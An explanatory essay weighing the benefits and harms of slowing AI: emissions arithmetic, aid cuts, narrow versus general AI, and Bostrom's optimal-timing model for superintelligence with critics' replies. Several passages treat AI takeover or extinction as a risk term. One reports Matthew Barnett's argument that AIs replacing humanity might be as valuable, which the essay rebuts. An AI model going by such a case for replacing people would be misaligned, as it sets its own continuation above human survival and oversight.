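Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that warming depends on the total ever emitted. (Methane breaks down within a few decades, so its effect depends more on current emissions.) According to UNEP, five more years at current levels, or about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, would add about 200 billion tonnes to the total and raise peak warming by 0.1°C. The table uses those figures to compare four simple paths, with all cuts following a straight line.

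| Path | Carbon dioxide emitted from now on (billion tonnes) | Extra warming |
|---|---|---|
| Start cutting now and reach zero in 30 years | 600 | 0.30°C |
| Wait 15 years for a breakthrough, then reach zero in 15 | 900 | 0.45°C |
| Wait 10 years for a breakthrough, then reach zero in 10 | 600 | 0.30°C |
| Start cutting now, and a breakthrough after 10 years brings emissions to zero in 10 more | 467 | 0.23°C |

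The first two paths both reach zero in 30 years, but waiting adds 300 billion tonnes, almost as much as UNEP's whole removal target. A breakthrough ten years from now would match the steady path only if it let the world replace nearly all its power stations, furnaces and vehicles in the following decade. That might be possible if AI also provided robots to do the building, but relying on it would be risky. Later removal could bring the temperature back down, but UNEP warns that every additional year above 1.5°C raises the risk of irreversible changes to ice sheets, permafrost and corals.

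The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the extra warming from slowing AI down. Suppose the breakthrough comes after 20 years instead of 10. If the world is already cutting emissions steadily, the delay adds 133 billion tonnes, or about 0.07°C, because by then there is little left to cut. If the world does nothing until the breakthrough, the delay adds 400 billion tonnes, or 0.2°C, about three times as much.

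### A boom powered by gas

Companies that need power quickly often choose gas, because wind and solar farms can wait years for a grid connection. The IEA expects gas and coal to supply over 40 percent of the extra electricity for data centres up to 2030.

If data centres grew to 1,700 terawatt-hours by 2035 and gas supplied all the growth, they would add about half a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Over thirty years, that would be 15 billion tonnes, enough to warm the planet by less than a hundredth of a degree, plus some warming from leaked methane. So a boom of the size the IEA considers would do little harm by itself. Transformative AI might use far more electricity. At 10,000 terawatt-hours, a third of what the world uses now, gas would emit 4 billion tonnes a year. That is nearly three times the emissions the IEA estimates AI could save, and would cancel out most or all of the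 savings Stern estimates.

The boom also competes with clean energy for money. Nearly 30 percent of venture capital went to AI in 2025, while investment in energy start-ups fell for the third year in a row, to $27 billion. But technology companies have also agreed to buy power from new kinds of nuclear and geothermal plant at prices that few other customers would pay. If costs fall as more of these plants are built, as they did for solar, the early orders could make the technologies cheaper for everyone.

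AI could affect emissions much more through economic growth than through its electricity use. Suppose AI makes the world economy grow by 10 percent a year, while emissions per dollar of output keep falling by 2 percent a year, roughly their recent pace. Emissions would then double in about nine years. Emissions per dollar could fall faster than that, because a much richer world could afford to replace its coal plants early, and growth that came mostly from software would need less energy than growth from steel and flights. But they would have to fall by about 9 percent a year, more than four times as fast as now, just to keep total emissions level.

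## Would slowing AI make the alternatives any likelier?

A cheap, proven policy is a reason to slow AI only if the slowdown makes somebody more likely to adopt it. Governments can hand out cash, tax tobacco and build power lines while AI advances. What matters is how much the chance of adoption changes:

*Benefit of slowing AI = value of the policy × (chance of adoption if AI slows − chance of adoption if it does not)*

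Suppose a health programme would save a million lives a year, and the chance that donors pay for it is 10 percent now and 12 percent if AI slows. The expected benefit of slowing AI is then 20,000 lives a year, not a million. If a slowdown made donors less likely to pay, the programme would be a reason not to slow AI.

### Money

Technology companies are investing far more in AI than rich countries spend on the world's poor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other equipment. Some of this pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets. Fitzgerald calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that the first four companies spent more than $210 billion between July and September, 84 percent more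 than a year earlier.

The main donor countries gave $174 billion in foreign aid in 2025, according to the OECD (2026). The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) puts the 2026 total at $152 billion, in 2024 prices.

| | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Investment by the five technology companies, 2026 | Up to 828 |
| Cutting extreme poverty to 1 percent of the world, $3.00 line | About 500 |
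| Cutting extreme poverty to 1 percent of the world, $2.15 line | 304 |
| Foreign aid from the main donors, 2026 | 152 |
| The two large health programmes costed earlier | 88 |

If the companies stopped building data centres, very little of their money would go to the poor. Four of the five spent more on investment between July and September than their operations brought in, and some are borrowing to cover the difference. Lenders would look for other borrowers who could pay interest, and giving away malaria nets brings in no money to pay it. The companies would probably return much of the rest to shareholders. Americans give about 2 percent of national income to charity, and roughly 6 percent of that goes to international causes. If shareholders received the whole $828 billion and gave at those rates, about $1 billion would go to international causes.

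Slowing AI could even reduce charitable giving, because some large pledges depend on AI companies staying valuable. In October 2025 OpenAI's foundation, which owned about a quarter of the company, promised $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting against AI's dangers. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. These are only promises, and some of the money would pay for more work on AI.

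Taxes are a more reliable way to get private money to poor countries. Barreix Sibils, Anderle and colleagues (2026), in *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding*, estimate that a 3 percent tax on the wealth of the very richest people could prevent 29.5 million deaths in 59 poorer countries by 2030. That assumes governments would impose the tax and use the revenue to help poor countries, which they have been unwilling to do. They could also impose it without slowing AI, and it would raise more if AI made the richest people richer.

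Slowing AI might help the alternatives by lowering interest rates, even if donors gave no more. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that technology companies' borrowing could make it more expensive for other businesses to raise money. If less borrowing reduced a developer's interest rate from 10 to 9.5 percent, power from the solar farm in the earlier example would cost 6.9 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 7.2. But an abrupt stop could make the alternatives harder to fund. Worries about AI spending helped to reduce the value of large technology companies by more than $1 trillion in one day in October. A lasting crash would reduce tax revenue in donor countries, which are already cutting aid partly because their budgets are tight.

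### Talent

If AI companies stopped hiring, many AI researchers would probably go back to finance or to work such as online advertising. In 2011 Jeff Hammerbacher, who had led Facebook's early data team, complained that the best minds of his generation were working out how to make people click on ads. Some researchers would return to science. Amodei, for example, was a biophysicist before he moved into AI.

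Even if slowing AI led many of its developers to move into medical research, the effect on medicine would be modest. If 10,000 people develop the most advanced general AI systems and a tenth of them would otherwise do medical research, that would add 1,000 people to a field that already has tens of thousands of top researchers by Piper's count. Much of the delay in medicine also comes from trials. Clinics in poor countries are short of nurses and medicines, which machine-learning experts can't supply.

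AI has also drawn in people who worry about it. The British charity 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, covered global poverty and other causes until 2025, when it announced that it would concentrate on AI. A slowdown might free some of these people for other work, but governments would need many of them to design and enforce it.

### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

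Foreign aid fell by 23 percent in 2025, the largest fall on record. American aid fell by 57 percent, as the Trump administration dissolved the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The OECD expects health aid in 2026 to be 29 to 46 percent lower than in 2024, and aid for malaria control to be as much as 60 percent lower.

Several groups have estimated how many people will die because of the aid cuts. The Center for Global Development (2025), a Washington think tank, multiplied the cuts in American spending by the estimated number of lives saved per dollar, assuming one life for every $3,457 of health aid and one for every $17,837 of food and emergency aid. Miolene (2026), in *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end*, reports a running count by the infectious disease modeler Brooke Nichols. *The Lancet Global Health* published a longer forecast, *Impact of two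 decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), based on the past relationship between aid and death rates.

| Estimate | What it covers | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Global Development | American cuts in the 2025 budget year | 500,000 to 1 million |
| Nichols, in Miolene | American cuts, up to February 2026 | Over 787,000 |
| Barreix Sibils and colleagues | All donors' cuts, 59 countries, up to 2030 | 7.9 million |
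| *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance*, current trends | All donors' cuts, 93 countries, up to 2030 | 9.4 million |
| The same, with severe cuts | All donors' cuts, 93 countries, up to 2030 | 22.6 million |

These are all estimates, not counts of actual deaths. The first range is wide mainly because American health spending was much higher in 2024 than in 2023, so the size of the cut depends on the year chosen for comparison. The calculation assumes that officials cut good and bad programmes equally and that nobody replaced the lost money. In practice, officials gave some priority to aid that saves lives, and Nigeria added $200 million to its own health budget. The think tank itself says that estimates of lives lost "remain guesswork" until better data arrive.

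The forecasts to 2030 have a different weakness, in that they may overstate how many deaths aid prevents. Barreix Sibils and colleagues found that death rates were 24 percent lower where aid exceeded $52 per person a year than where it was below about $12. In a country where 8 people in 1,000 die each year, that would be about two fewer deaths per 1,000 people for at least $40,000 more aid, or at least $20,000 per death prevented. An effect of that size is believable, but a capable new government might both attract donors and run better clinics, in which case some of the difference in death rates would be due to the government rather than the aid.

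There is direct evidence that people have died because of the USAID cuts, although the American government denies it. Associated Press reporters have documented deaths in Nepal, Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia linked to the cuts, according to ABC News' *What to know about USAID* (2026). The full number may never be known, partly because many of the people who recorded deaths lost their jobs in the cuts. Hindustan Times' *How many people are dying as a result of USAID’s demise?* (2026) puts the toll below the academic estimates but above what Elon Musk, who helped close the agency, will admit.

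A lack of money does not explain the cuts. The cuts behind the estimate of 500,000 to 1 million deaths totaled about $5 billion, less than the five technology companies spend in three days. Congress kept global health funding roughly constant, but the administration left billions of it unspent, according to a report covered in Common Dreams' *Health Aid Cuts in Secret Trump Deals Will Inflict 'Preventable' Death, Disease* (2026).

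AI probably played little part in the decisions to cut aid. President Trump called USAID wasteful and poorly run, and Britain cut its aid to pay for defence. The OECD lists tight budgets, international tension, military spending and domestic priorities among the causes. It does not mention AI, and slowing AI would have removed none of the causes it lists. The OECD calls the cuts policy choices, and calculates that aid would have risen by 1.4 percent in 2026 if donors had kept giving the same share of their income.

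### Do promises about AI divert effort?

AI could still make it easier for politicians to neglect other solutions. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that AGI "gains default priority over other means, and indeed, all other ends". Its main example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about data centre emissions. He argued that people aren't organised to solve climate change, so it makes sense to build more data centres and let AGI solve it. The institute objects that this hides the need for political will and international cooperation.

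In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call claims about AGI a cover for abandoning the social contract. They cite California governor Gavin Newsom, who has suggested using AI to tackle homelessness, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has said AI could eliminate all diseases within five to ten years.

These examples show that powerful people make large promises, but not that anyone has cancelled a housing programme or a clean-energy project because of those promises. The AI Now Institute suggests that the same reasoning could lead governments to stop funding science, and connects it to the idea that AI will require governments to take the state apart and rebuild it. That idea was popular around the Department of Government Efficiency, the office Musk led while it was dismantling USAID, but its popularity there is weak evidence that it caused the cuts.

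The usual reply is that the neglect of poverty, disease and climate change is much older than AI. The United Nations set a target in 1970 for rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income in aid, and only four of the main donors exceeded it in 2025. The last time aid fell for three years in a row was from 1992 to 1995, after the Cold War ended. Governments had also been holding climate conferences for nearly thirty years before ChatGPT came out. AI is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, although it could still worsen the neglect by giving governments another excuse.

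If promises about AI do lead politicians to wait, slowing AI might not help. They could start using the tools they have, or they could keep waiting for a breakthrough that now takes longer to arrive. In the earlier climate example, delaying the breakthrough did about three times as much harm in a world that only waited for it as in one already cutting emissions. Critics of AGI promises therefore need to persuade people that the promises are no reason to wait, whether or not AI slows down.

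### Narrow AI without general AI

Unlike malaria nets, narrow AI would probably get more money if governments restricted general AI. Companies that already own data centres and employ machine-learning researchers would look for other profitable uses for them. Much of the effort might go into advertising and trading, but some would go into drug design and better batteries.

Von Wendt makes the case for this middle course in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*. He points out that most useful technology is specialised, and thinks AlphaFold is worth more to humanity than chatbots. A specialised system does not need a model of the world that includes itself, so he expects it not to seek power or resist being switched off. People can control it by controlling those who build and use it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies rush to build it, makes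 a similar argument about medicine. He says in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that research into gene therapy and cancer vaccines can continue without superintelligence, with help from narrow AI.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a different limit. He would allow AI to be very capable, able to do many kinds of work, or able to act on its own, but not all three at once to a high degree. He calls the permitted systems "Tool AI" and argues they could provide the benefits people want from AGI. Governments would limit the computing power companies use to train and run AI. Developers who combined all three properties would have to pay for any harm they caused, even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would get legal protection.

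Both proposals have become harder to carry out since they were written. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, a 2025 post by the blogger natezsharpe, used Aguirre's three properties to classify existing systems. AlphaFold was capable but narrow, and self-driving cars were capable and acted on their own. Language models such as Claude and GPT-4 were capable and general but "not agentic planners", so they did not carry out long plans by themselves. By late 2026 language models were carrying out such plans, and teams of them wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Aguirre's limits would now restrict products that companies already sell.

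General models also do much of the useful work that people once expected from narrow tools. AlphaFold and the systems that forecast India's monsoon and used phone records to find poor households in Togo were specialised, but the Nigerian English tutor and the assistant in Nairobi's clinics ran on general language models. Halting new general models would leave these uses in place, since the existing models would still work. But it would give up whatever better models could add, which might be a great deal in mathematics and programming and less in medicine, where trials would still take years.

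Von Wendt accepts that narrow systems could not match a superintelligence and might cost more to develop. He also warns that many narrow systems working together could come to behave like a general one. Conversely, a company can sell a general model as a tool for lawyers, and a customer can then write a short program that lets it act without supervision. A limit on computing power is easier to check than a definition of "general", but it weakens as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, then after five years a company could build a system that would once have needed 32 times the limit. Aguirre's liability rule adapts better because it depends on what a system can do.

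Narrow AI would also displace workers, as narrow machines such as power looms, mechanical telephone switches and factory robots did. But a narrow system affects fewer occupations at once, so the people it displaced would be more likely to find other work. Aguirre expects Tool AI to be highly disruptive but thinks governments could manage the disruption.

### Could AI overcome political obstacles?

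AI could make a solution cheaper, which would reduce the political will it needs. Many countries now build solar farms because the power is cheap, whatever their leaders think about the climate. A treatment that costs $40 a year needs much less generosity from donors than one that costs $28,000.

Better information can also help. Brazil's government audited randomly chosen towns and published the results. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8 percent, mostly because officials expected prosecution or other penalties besides losing votes.

 

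AI could make such audits much cheaper, and existing systems may already be good enough to help. But an audit works only if courts or voters punish what it finds. Better information would not have saved USAID, since Congress had already approved the money.

AI is less likely to help when an obstacle exists because somebody profits from it. Tobacco companies and coal owners can buy AI too, and can afford more of it than most health campaigners. Aguirre hopes that AI tools could help people cooperate and build better institutions, but he expects AGI to concentrate power in a few very large companies, which might control governments or be taken over by them. Rulers have often made concessions because they needed people's work and taxes. If AI supplied most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, ordinary people would have less to bargain with. A slower transition would give them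 more years in which they could use strikes to win concessions.

Sudden crises sometimes produce reforms that a slow decline does not. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places close to the Swing riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, a year before Parliament extended the vote. In March 2020 the US Congress took only weeks to add $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Foreign aid has also tended to rise in bad times. The OECD reports that it grew by 38 percent across the oil shocks of the 1970s and by 15 percent between 2019 and 2021, although donors now say they have little room to respond to new crises.

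Disruption can also help politicians who oppose aid win elections. Competition from Chinese imports may have tipped the 2016 election to Trump, whose second administration closed USAID. He might have won in 2024 anyway, and many other factors influenced both elections. But if a fast AI transition caused a similar backlash in several donor countries, the poorest people could lose aid because of job losses on another continent. Slowing AI seems more likely to protect aid by preventing that backlash than by freeing technology companies' money for it.

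## How do the harms of a fast transition weigh against the harms of delay?

Slowing AI might spare people years of disruption, but some people who would otherwise have lived to benefit from it would die before it arrived. Comparing these harms requires a common unit, usually the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year at half that quality of life counts as half a QALY.

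Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates how the harms of a fast transition compare with the harms of delay. It takes a person-affecting view, counting only the years that people alive today would gain or lose. Bostrom's main worry is that superintelligence might kill everyone, so the comparison here has to include extinction.

### Now or never

The average person alive today can expect to live about 40 more years. Bostrom assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will keep everyone's annual risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 percent. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average, with accidents causing many of the deaths. He assumes that if superintelligence goes badly, everyone dies at once.

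If *x* is the chance that it goes badly, launching now gives the average person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97 percent. With *m* for the yearly death rate and *q* for the quality of life, before (0) and after (1) the launch, the general rule is:

*Launch if x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)*

The result depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If better medicine raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest tolerable risk would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

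### How long to wait

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting for safety research to reduce the risk. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and researchers cut it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year reduces it to 45 percent, but 2.5 percent of people die in the meantime. As the risk falls, each further year of research removes less of it, while people keep dying at the same rate. In this example it stops being worth waiting after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19 percent. The formula is:

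*Best wait = (1 / r) × ln[ p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]*

Here *p₀* is the risk today and *r* is how fast it falls. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
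| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

The published table has 14 years where this one has 31, but the formula gives 31. Long waits are worthwhile only when the risk is high and falls slowly. If it falls fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting achieves little.

These figures depend heavily on other assumptions. If each future year counts for 3 percent less than the year before, the best choice for a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once.

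The model also overstates the deaths caused by short delays. A death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but it means that about 200 million people die every year. The true figure is about 61 million, or 0.75 percent of the population, because most people are still far from old age. A rough recalculation for this reference uses the real death rate and lets it rise as today's population ages. For a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait increases from eight months to about ten years. The case for hurrying is therefore weaker than Bostrom's table suggests, on his own view of who counts.

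### A pause just before deployment

Bostrom prefers a short pause after AGI is built to a long one before, because safety researchers can then test AGI itself, rather than only weaker systems, and use it to help them. He assumes that they would cut the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent for the next year, and about 5 percent for several years after that.

In this version of the model, if AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50 percent, the best pause is about 16 months. If someone could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for the same 16 months. In another version, researchers keep testing the system, and its developers launch early if it passes and wait if it fails.

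Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI depends on his assumption that safety research will advance rapidly once AGI is reached. It also requires a developer to pause for 16 months just when launching would be most profitable. Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is a few months ahead of its rivals, so a company that paused alone would probably lose its lead before the pause ended.

### Adding a hard transition

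There is no transition in any of these models. Death rates fall and life improves on the day of the launch. The following extension is this reference's own and not Bostrom's. It adds a hard period of *T* years, in which people die at rate *m_T* and live at quality *q_T*, before the better medicine arrives. Launching then beats the status quo if:

*(1 − x) × [ q_T × (1 − e^(−m_T × T)) / m_T + e^(−m_T × T) × q₁ / m₁ ] > q₀ / m₀*

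The first part in the square brackets is the value people get from the hard years. The second is the share of people who survive those years, multiplied by the life they can then expect.

Suppose the hard period lasts ten years, everyone's quality of life is half what it is now, and the annual death rate stays at 1 in 40. Halving everyone's quality of life is a severe assumption, because it includes people whose jobs AI never affects. About 78 percent of people survive the decade. If survivors can then expect 60 more years, the average person gets 4.4 QALYs during the transition and 46.7 after it, for a total of 51.2. A 22 percent risk of immediate death would bring that total down to 40.

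| What happens before the better medicine arrives | Tolerable risk if it gives people 60 years | If it gives them 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives at once | 33% | 97% |
| Ten ordinary years | 28% | 96% |
| Ten years at half quality | 22% | 96% |
| The same, with a death rate 40% higher | 14% | 96% |
| The same, with the death rate doubled | 1% | 95% |
| Ten years at half quality, after other policies have raised the baseline to 45 years | 12% | 96% |

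A 40 percent rise in the death rate is about what Russia went through between 1990 and 1994. The last row assumes that the disruption interrupts the other policies. If those policies keep working through the hard decade, the figure is 14 percent instead of 12.

The harms of the transition can decide whether launching transformative AI is worthwhile if the gains are modest, but they hardly affect the answer if the gains are as large as 1,400 years of good health, which would be worth almost any hardship. Disagreements about the harms of the transition may therefore really be about whether medicine can slow ageing.

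When the progress of medicine is uncertain, even a small chance of an enormous lifespan dominates the average. If there is a 10 percent chance of 1,400 years of life and a 90 percent chance of 60, the tolerable risk with a hard decade is 74 percent, much closer to the optimistic case. Someone who thinks the thousandth year of life is worth less than the fiftieth will give this chance less weight. Bostrom makes only a mild adjustment of this kind. Before he discounts the future, he values 1,400 years at about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times.

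Most critics of a fast transition want a slower one, so comparing "now" with "never" doesn't show whether they are right. Suppose a slower transition causes no hardship but delivers the medicine later. If we leave extinction aside, the same formulas give the longest extra delay worth accepting to avoid the hardship of a fast transition.

| What the fast transition is like | Extra delay worth accepting for 60 years | For 1,400 years |
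|---|---|---|
| Ten years at half quality | 13 years | 2 months |
| The same, with a death rate 40% higher | 35 years | 4 years |
| The same, with the death rate doubled | Over 150 years | 11 years |

With real death rates, the two months would be about half a year. In the 1,400-year case, hardship alone justifies almost no delay, but deaths justify considerable delay, because anyone who dies in the transition misses everything that comes after it. A critic who accepts Bostrom's hopes for medicine should therefore put more emphasis on deaths and less on lost wages, though the two are connected, because losing a long-held job raises the risk of death.

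Whether to hurry or wait also depends on when the danger comes. Bostrom thinks the world may become more dangerous shortly before superintelligence, for example because weaker AI helps people make biological weapons. That would be a reason to get through this period quickly, although any extra deaths the launch itself causes are a reason to wait.

### Objections to counting only people alive today

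The paper shocked Haggstrom, partly because Bostrom's earlier work had stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. On the forum LessWrong, one critic compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of a sociopath who would kill anyone to stay alive. The critic added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled humanity's survival on very slim chances of immortality.

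Bostrom replied that he does not consider the view correct on its own, but that it may be part of a better view and so is worth working out. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none, and that a politician who heard that everyone would become infertile but otherwise live happily would call it a catastrophe.

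Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber reported in 2019 that most people they surveyed did not find human extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed 80 percent of humanity. But most did find it uniquely bad when asked to imagine that the future would otherwise be long and very good.

In the model, even a little concern for later generations justifies a longer delay. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, people who care only about their own lifespans should launch after about 9 years, when the risk is 32 percent. People who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations should wait about 22 years, until the risk is 16 percent.

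Haggstrom also objects that the model measures wellbeing and mostly ignores what people want. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He may well be right, since 56 percent of Americans in a 2013 Pew Research Center survey said they would not want medical treatment that let them live to 120. But they may have been imagining decades of frailty, which is not what Bostrom has in mind. Bostrom points to a study of hospital patients over 80, most of whom would give up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health.

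Many people would also put their children's safety before their own lifespan. Bostrom accepts this but notes that people love their parents and grandparents too, which favors a faster transition. He thinks these two concerns roughly cancel. His argument applies to living relatives, but not to grandchildren who have yet to be born.

Another reader pointed out that, in the simplest model, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is mathematically the same as certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find that monstrous, yet by most standards it would be less bad than the gamble, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom answered that 97 percent is only the point at which life expectancy breaks even, and that the model is not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable, although the table giving the figure is headed "Acceptable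 AI-risk". He added that killing people in a lottery may be worse than letting a risky technology go ahead, even if the numbers match.

Some readers worried about outcomes worse than death, such as a world in which a few people control superintelligence and treat everyone else as they please. The formula can include such outcomes by making *q₁* negative for the people at the bottom, but Bostrom leaves them out. Others complained that he doesn't estimate the chance that medicine will greatly extend lives without superintelligence. He agrees that the prospect of such a breakthrough could justify waiting for decades, but he thinks progress has been slow so far.

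Bostrom writes that the paper does not by itself support any policy. Haggstrom thinks this lets Bostrom defend a harmless calculation while readers take away a reckless recommendation, and that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this calculation first. Bostrom conceded that people might well quote it that way. The worry was reasonable, since Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) headed his summary of the paper in *Import AI 445* with the words "so we should go for it".

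### Barnett's case against delay

Matthew Barnett favours going faster. He co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so he has a financial interest in the answer. He argues that delaying AI would kill people whom faster medical progress would have saved, and compares a government that enforces a pause to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. He thinks speed is the sensible choice for people alive today if the risk of extinction is fairly low, for example below 15 percent, but accepts that a high risk would reverse this.

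The usual reply is that extinction would also wipe out every future generation, so even a tiny reduction in the risk is worth years of delay. Barnett objects that this gives almost no weight to the eight billion people alive now. He also argues that an AI takeover would differ from an asteroid strike, because the AIs would survive and might build a civilisation with as much wellbeing as a human one. He therefore thinks that people who want delay for the sake of the long-term future mostly care about the human species rather than wellbeing as such.

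This part of Barnett's case depends on AIs having experiences that matter, and nobody knows whether they do. He says we should treat a human civilisation and an AI one as equally valuable until there is better evidence. But if nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would be worth anything, and replacing humanity with one can't be reversed, that is a good reason to wait and find out. Some of his readers also simply want humanity to continue and see no need to justify this by adding up wellbeing.

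The surgeon comparison leaves out the risk to other people. A government would be right to stop an operation that might kill everyone in the hospital, including healthy visitors. Barnett's point about living people is stronger, but it also applies to the harms of a fast transition. A clerk who loses her career to AI is alive today, as are her children, so anyone who puts living people first has to count what happens to them in full.

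### A model based on money

Bostrom mainly measures extra years of life, while Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, look at extra income. They compare a world economy that keeps growing at 1.75 percent a year with one run by AI, which would grow far faster unless the AI killed everyone at the start. They then calculate how much risk of extinction a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept.

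The answer depends on how quickly extra money stops making people better off. If consumption is *C*, measured as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, they set welfare at:

*u(C) = (C^(1 − θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)*

When θ is 1, this becomes the logarithm of *C*, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. Welfare has an upper limit when θ is above 1, however much consumption grows. Growiec and Prettner consider values above 1 more realistic.

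With growth of 30 percent a year and future welfare discounted at 3 percent, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 45 percent if θ is 1, 0.28 percent if θ is 1.5, and about 1 in 87,000 if θ is 2. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 0.0028 percent, but its table shows 0.0028 as a fraction.) Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe.

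These results favor caution largely because of an assumption about how well off people already are. The published figures imply that average consumption today is about 47,000 times the minimum for survival. At that level, almost everyone would already be near the model's maximum well-being and have very little to gain from growth. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the average person consumes $22 a day and hundreds of millions live on about $2. If average consumption were 10 times the minimum, the same formulas would give a tolerable risk of about 20 percent for θ = 1.5. A person living on twice the minimum could rationally accept a risk of nearly 50 percent, provided the growth reached her.

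The economist Charles Jones found in 2024 that the tolerable risk is also much higher if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes, because extra years of life stay valuable after extra money has stopped mattering. For someone who is already comfortable, faster growth alone is a poor reason to risk extinction. The large gap between this model and Bostrom's therefore comes mostly from what each assumes AI will deliver.

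### Who gains and who pays

The gamble can be good on average and still be bad for some people. Bostrom says that the old, the ill and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young, healthy and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Many governments give extra weight to the worst-off when they judge a policy, and he argues that doing so here would favour an earlier launch.

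This argument is weaker for old people if the transition is hard. Suppose better medicine would eventually add 20 years to anyone's life expectancy, and each person's yearly risk of death stays constant until that medicine arrives.

| | Years left without AI | Tolerable risk if the medicine arrives at once | Tolerable risk after ten years at half quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 | 60 | 25% | 17% |
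| Aged 80 | 8 | 71% | 26% |

Only about 29 percent of the 80-year-olds live long enough to get the medicine, so most of them go through the disruption without benefiting. If a secure pension kept their quality of life from falling during the transition, they could tolerate a risk of 42 percent. A fast transition benefits old people only if it brings treatments within a few years, which clinical trials make difficult.

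For the poor, the case for accepting the risk of a fast transition depends on whether the gains reach them. Bostrom sets aside the possibility that some countries or individuals will benefit much more than others. If only a tenth of people got the 1,400 years and the rest lived as long as they do now, average life expectancy would be 176 years, and the tolerable risk based on that average would still be 77 percent. But the other nine-tenths would bear that risk and gain nothing. Poor people already go without many cheap medicines, so it is optimistic to assume that they would get life-extending treatment early.

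Existing policies could also help poor people the most. In the extension above, raising the baseline by five years reduced the tolerable risk from 22 to 12 percent, and a five-year gain is plausible where many people die of conditions that doctors can already treat. Concern for the worst-off might therefore favour providing vaccines and clinics first, if someone is willing to fund them.

Rich people are better protected whatever happens. Someone with shares in AI companies may gain from the same layoffs that ruin a call-centre worker in Manila. The people who decide how fast to go are mostly rich, and many own such shares. Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders and company heads who are unusually willing to take risks, or under pressure from rivals, may take the gamble for everyone. There could also be a bias towards delay. Bostrom warns that if the people in charge are never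 very old or very ill, they may keep postponing the launch because waiting always suits them.

### Consent

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, which a surgeon needs from a patient however good the odds are. He wants a solid majority of the world's people to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom says that one can study the trade-offs without settling who should make the choice, and that the actual decision process will probably not be very legitimate.

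The available polls suggest that no such majority exists. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. The institute is not neutral, but a Gallup survey that year had a similar result, with 80 percent of Americans wanting the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

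There is less evidence from elsewhere. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited and 16 percent were more excited than concerned. Younger people tended to be more enthusiastic than older ones, the opposite of what we would expect from Bostrom's calculation if people judged AI by how many years they had left. Most respondents were probably thinking about chatbots and jobs rather than rejuvenation, so their answers are weak evidence of whether people would accept his bargain if they believed in it. Opinion may also have changed since 2025.

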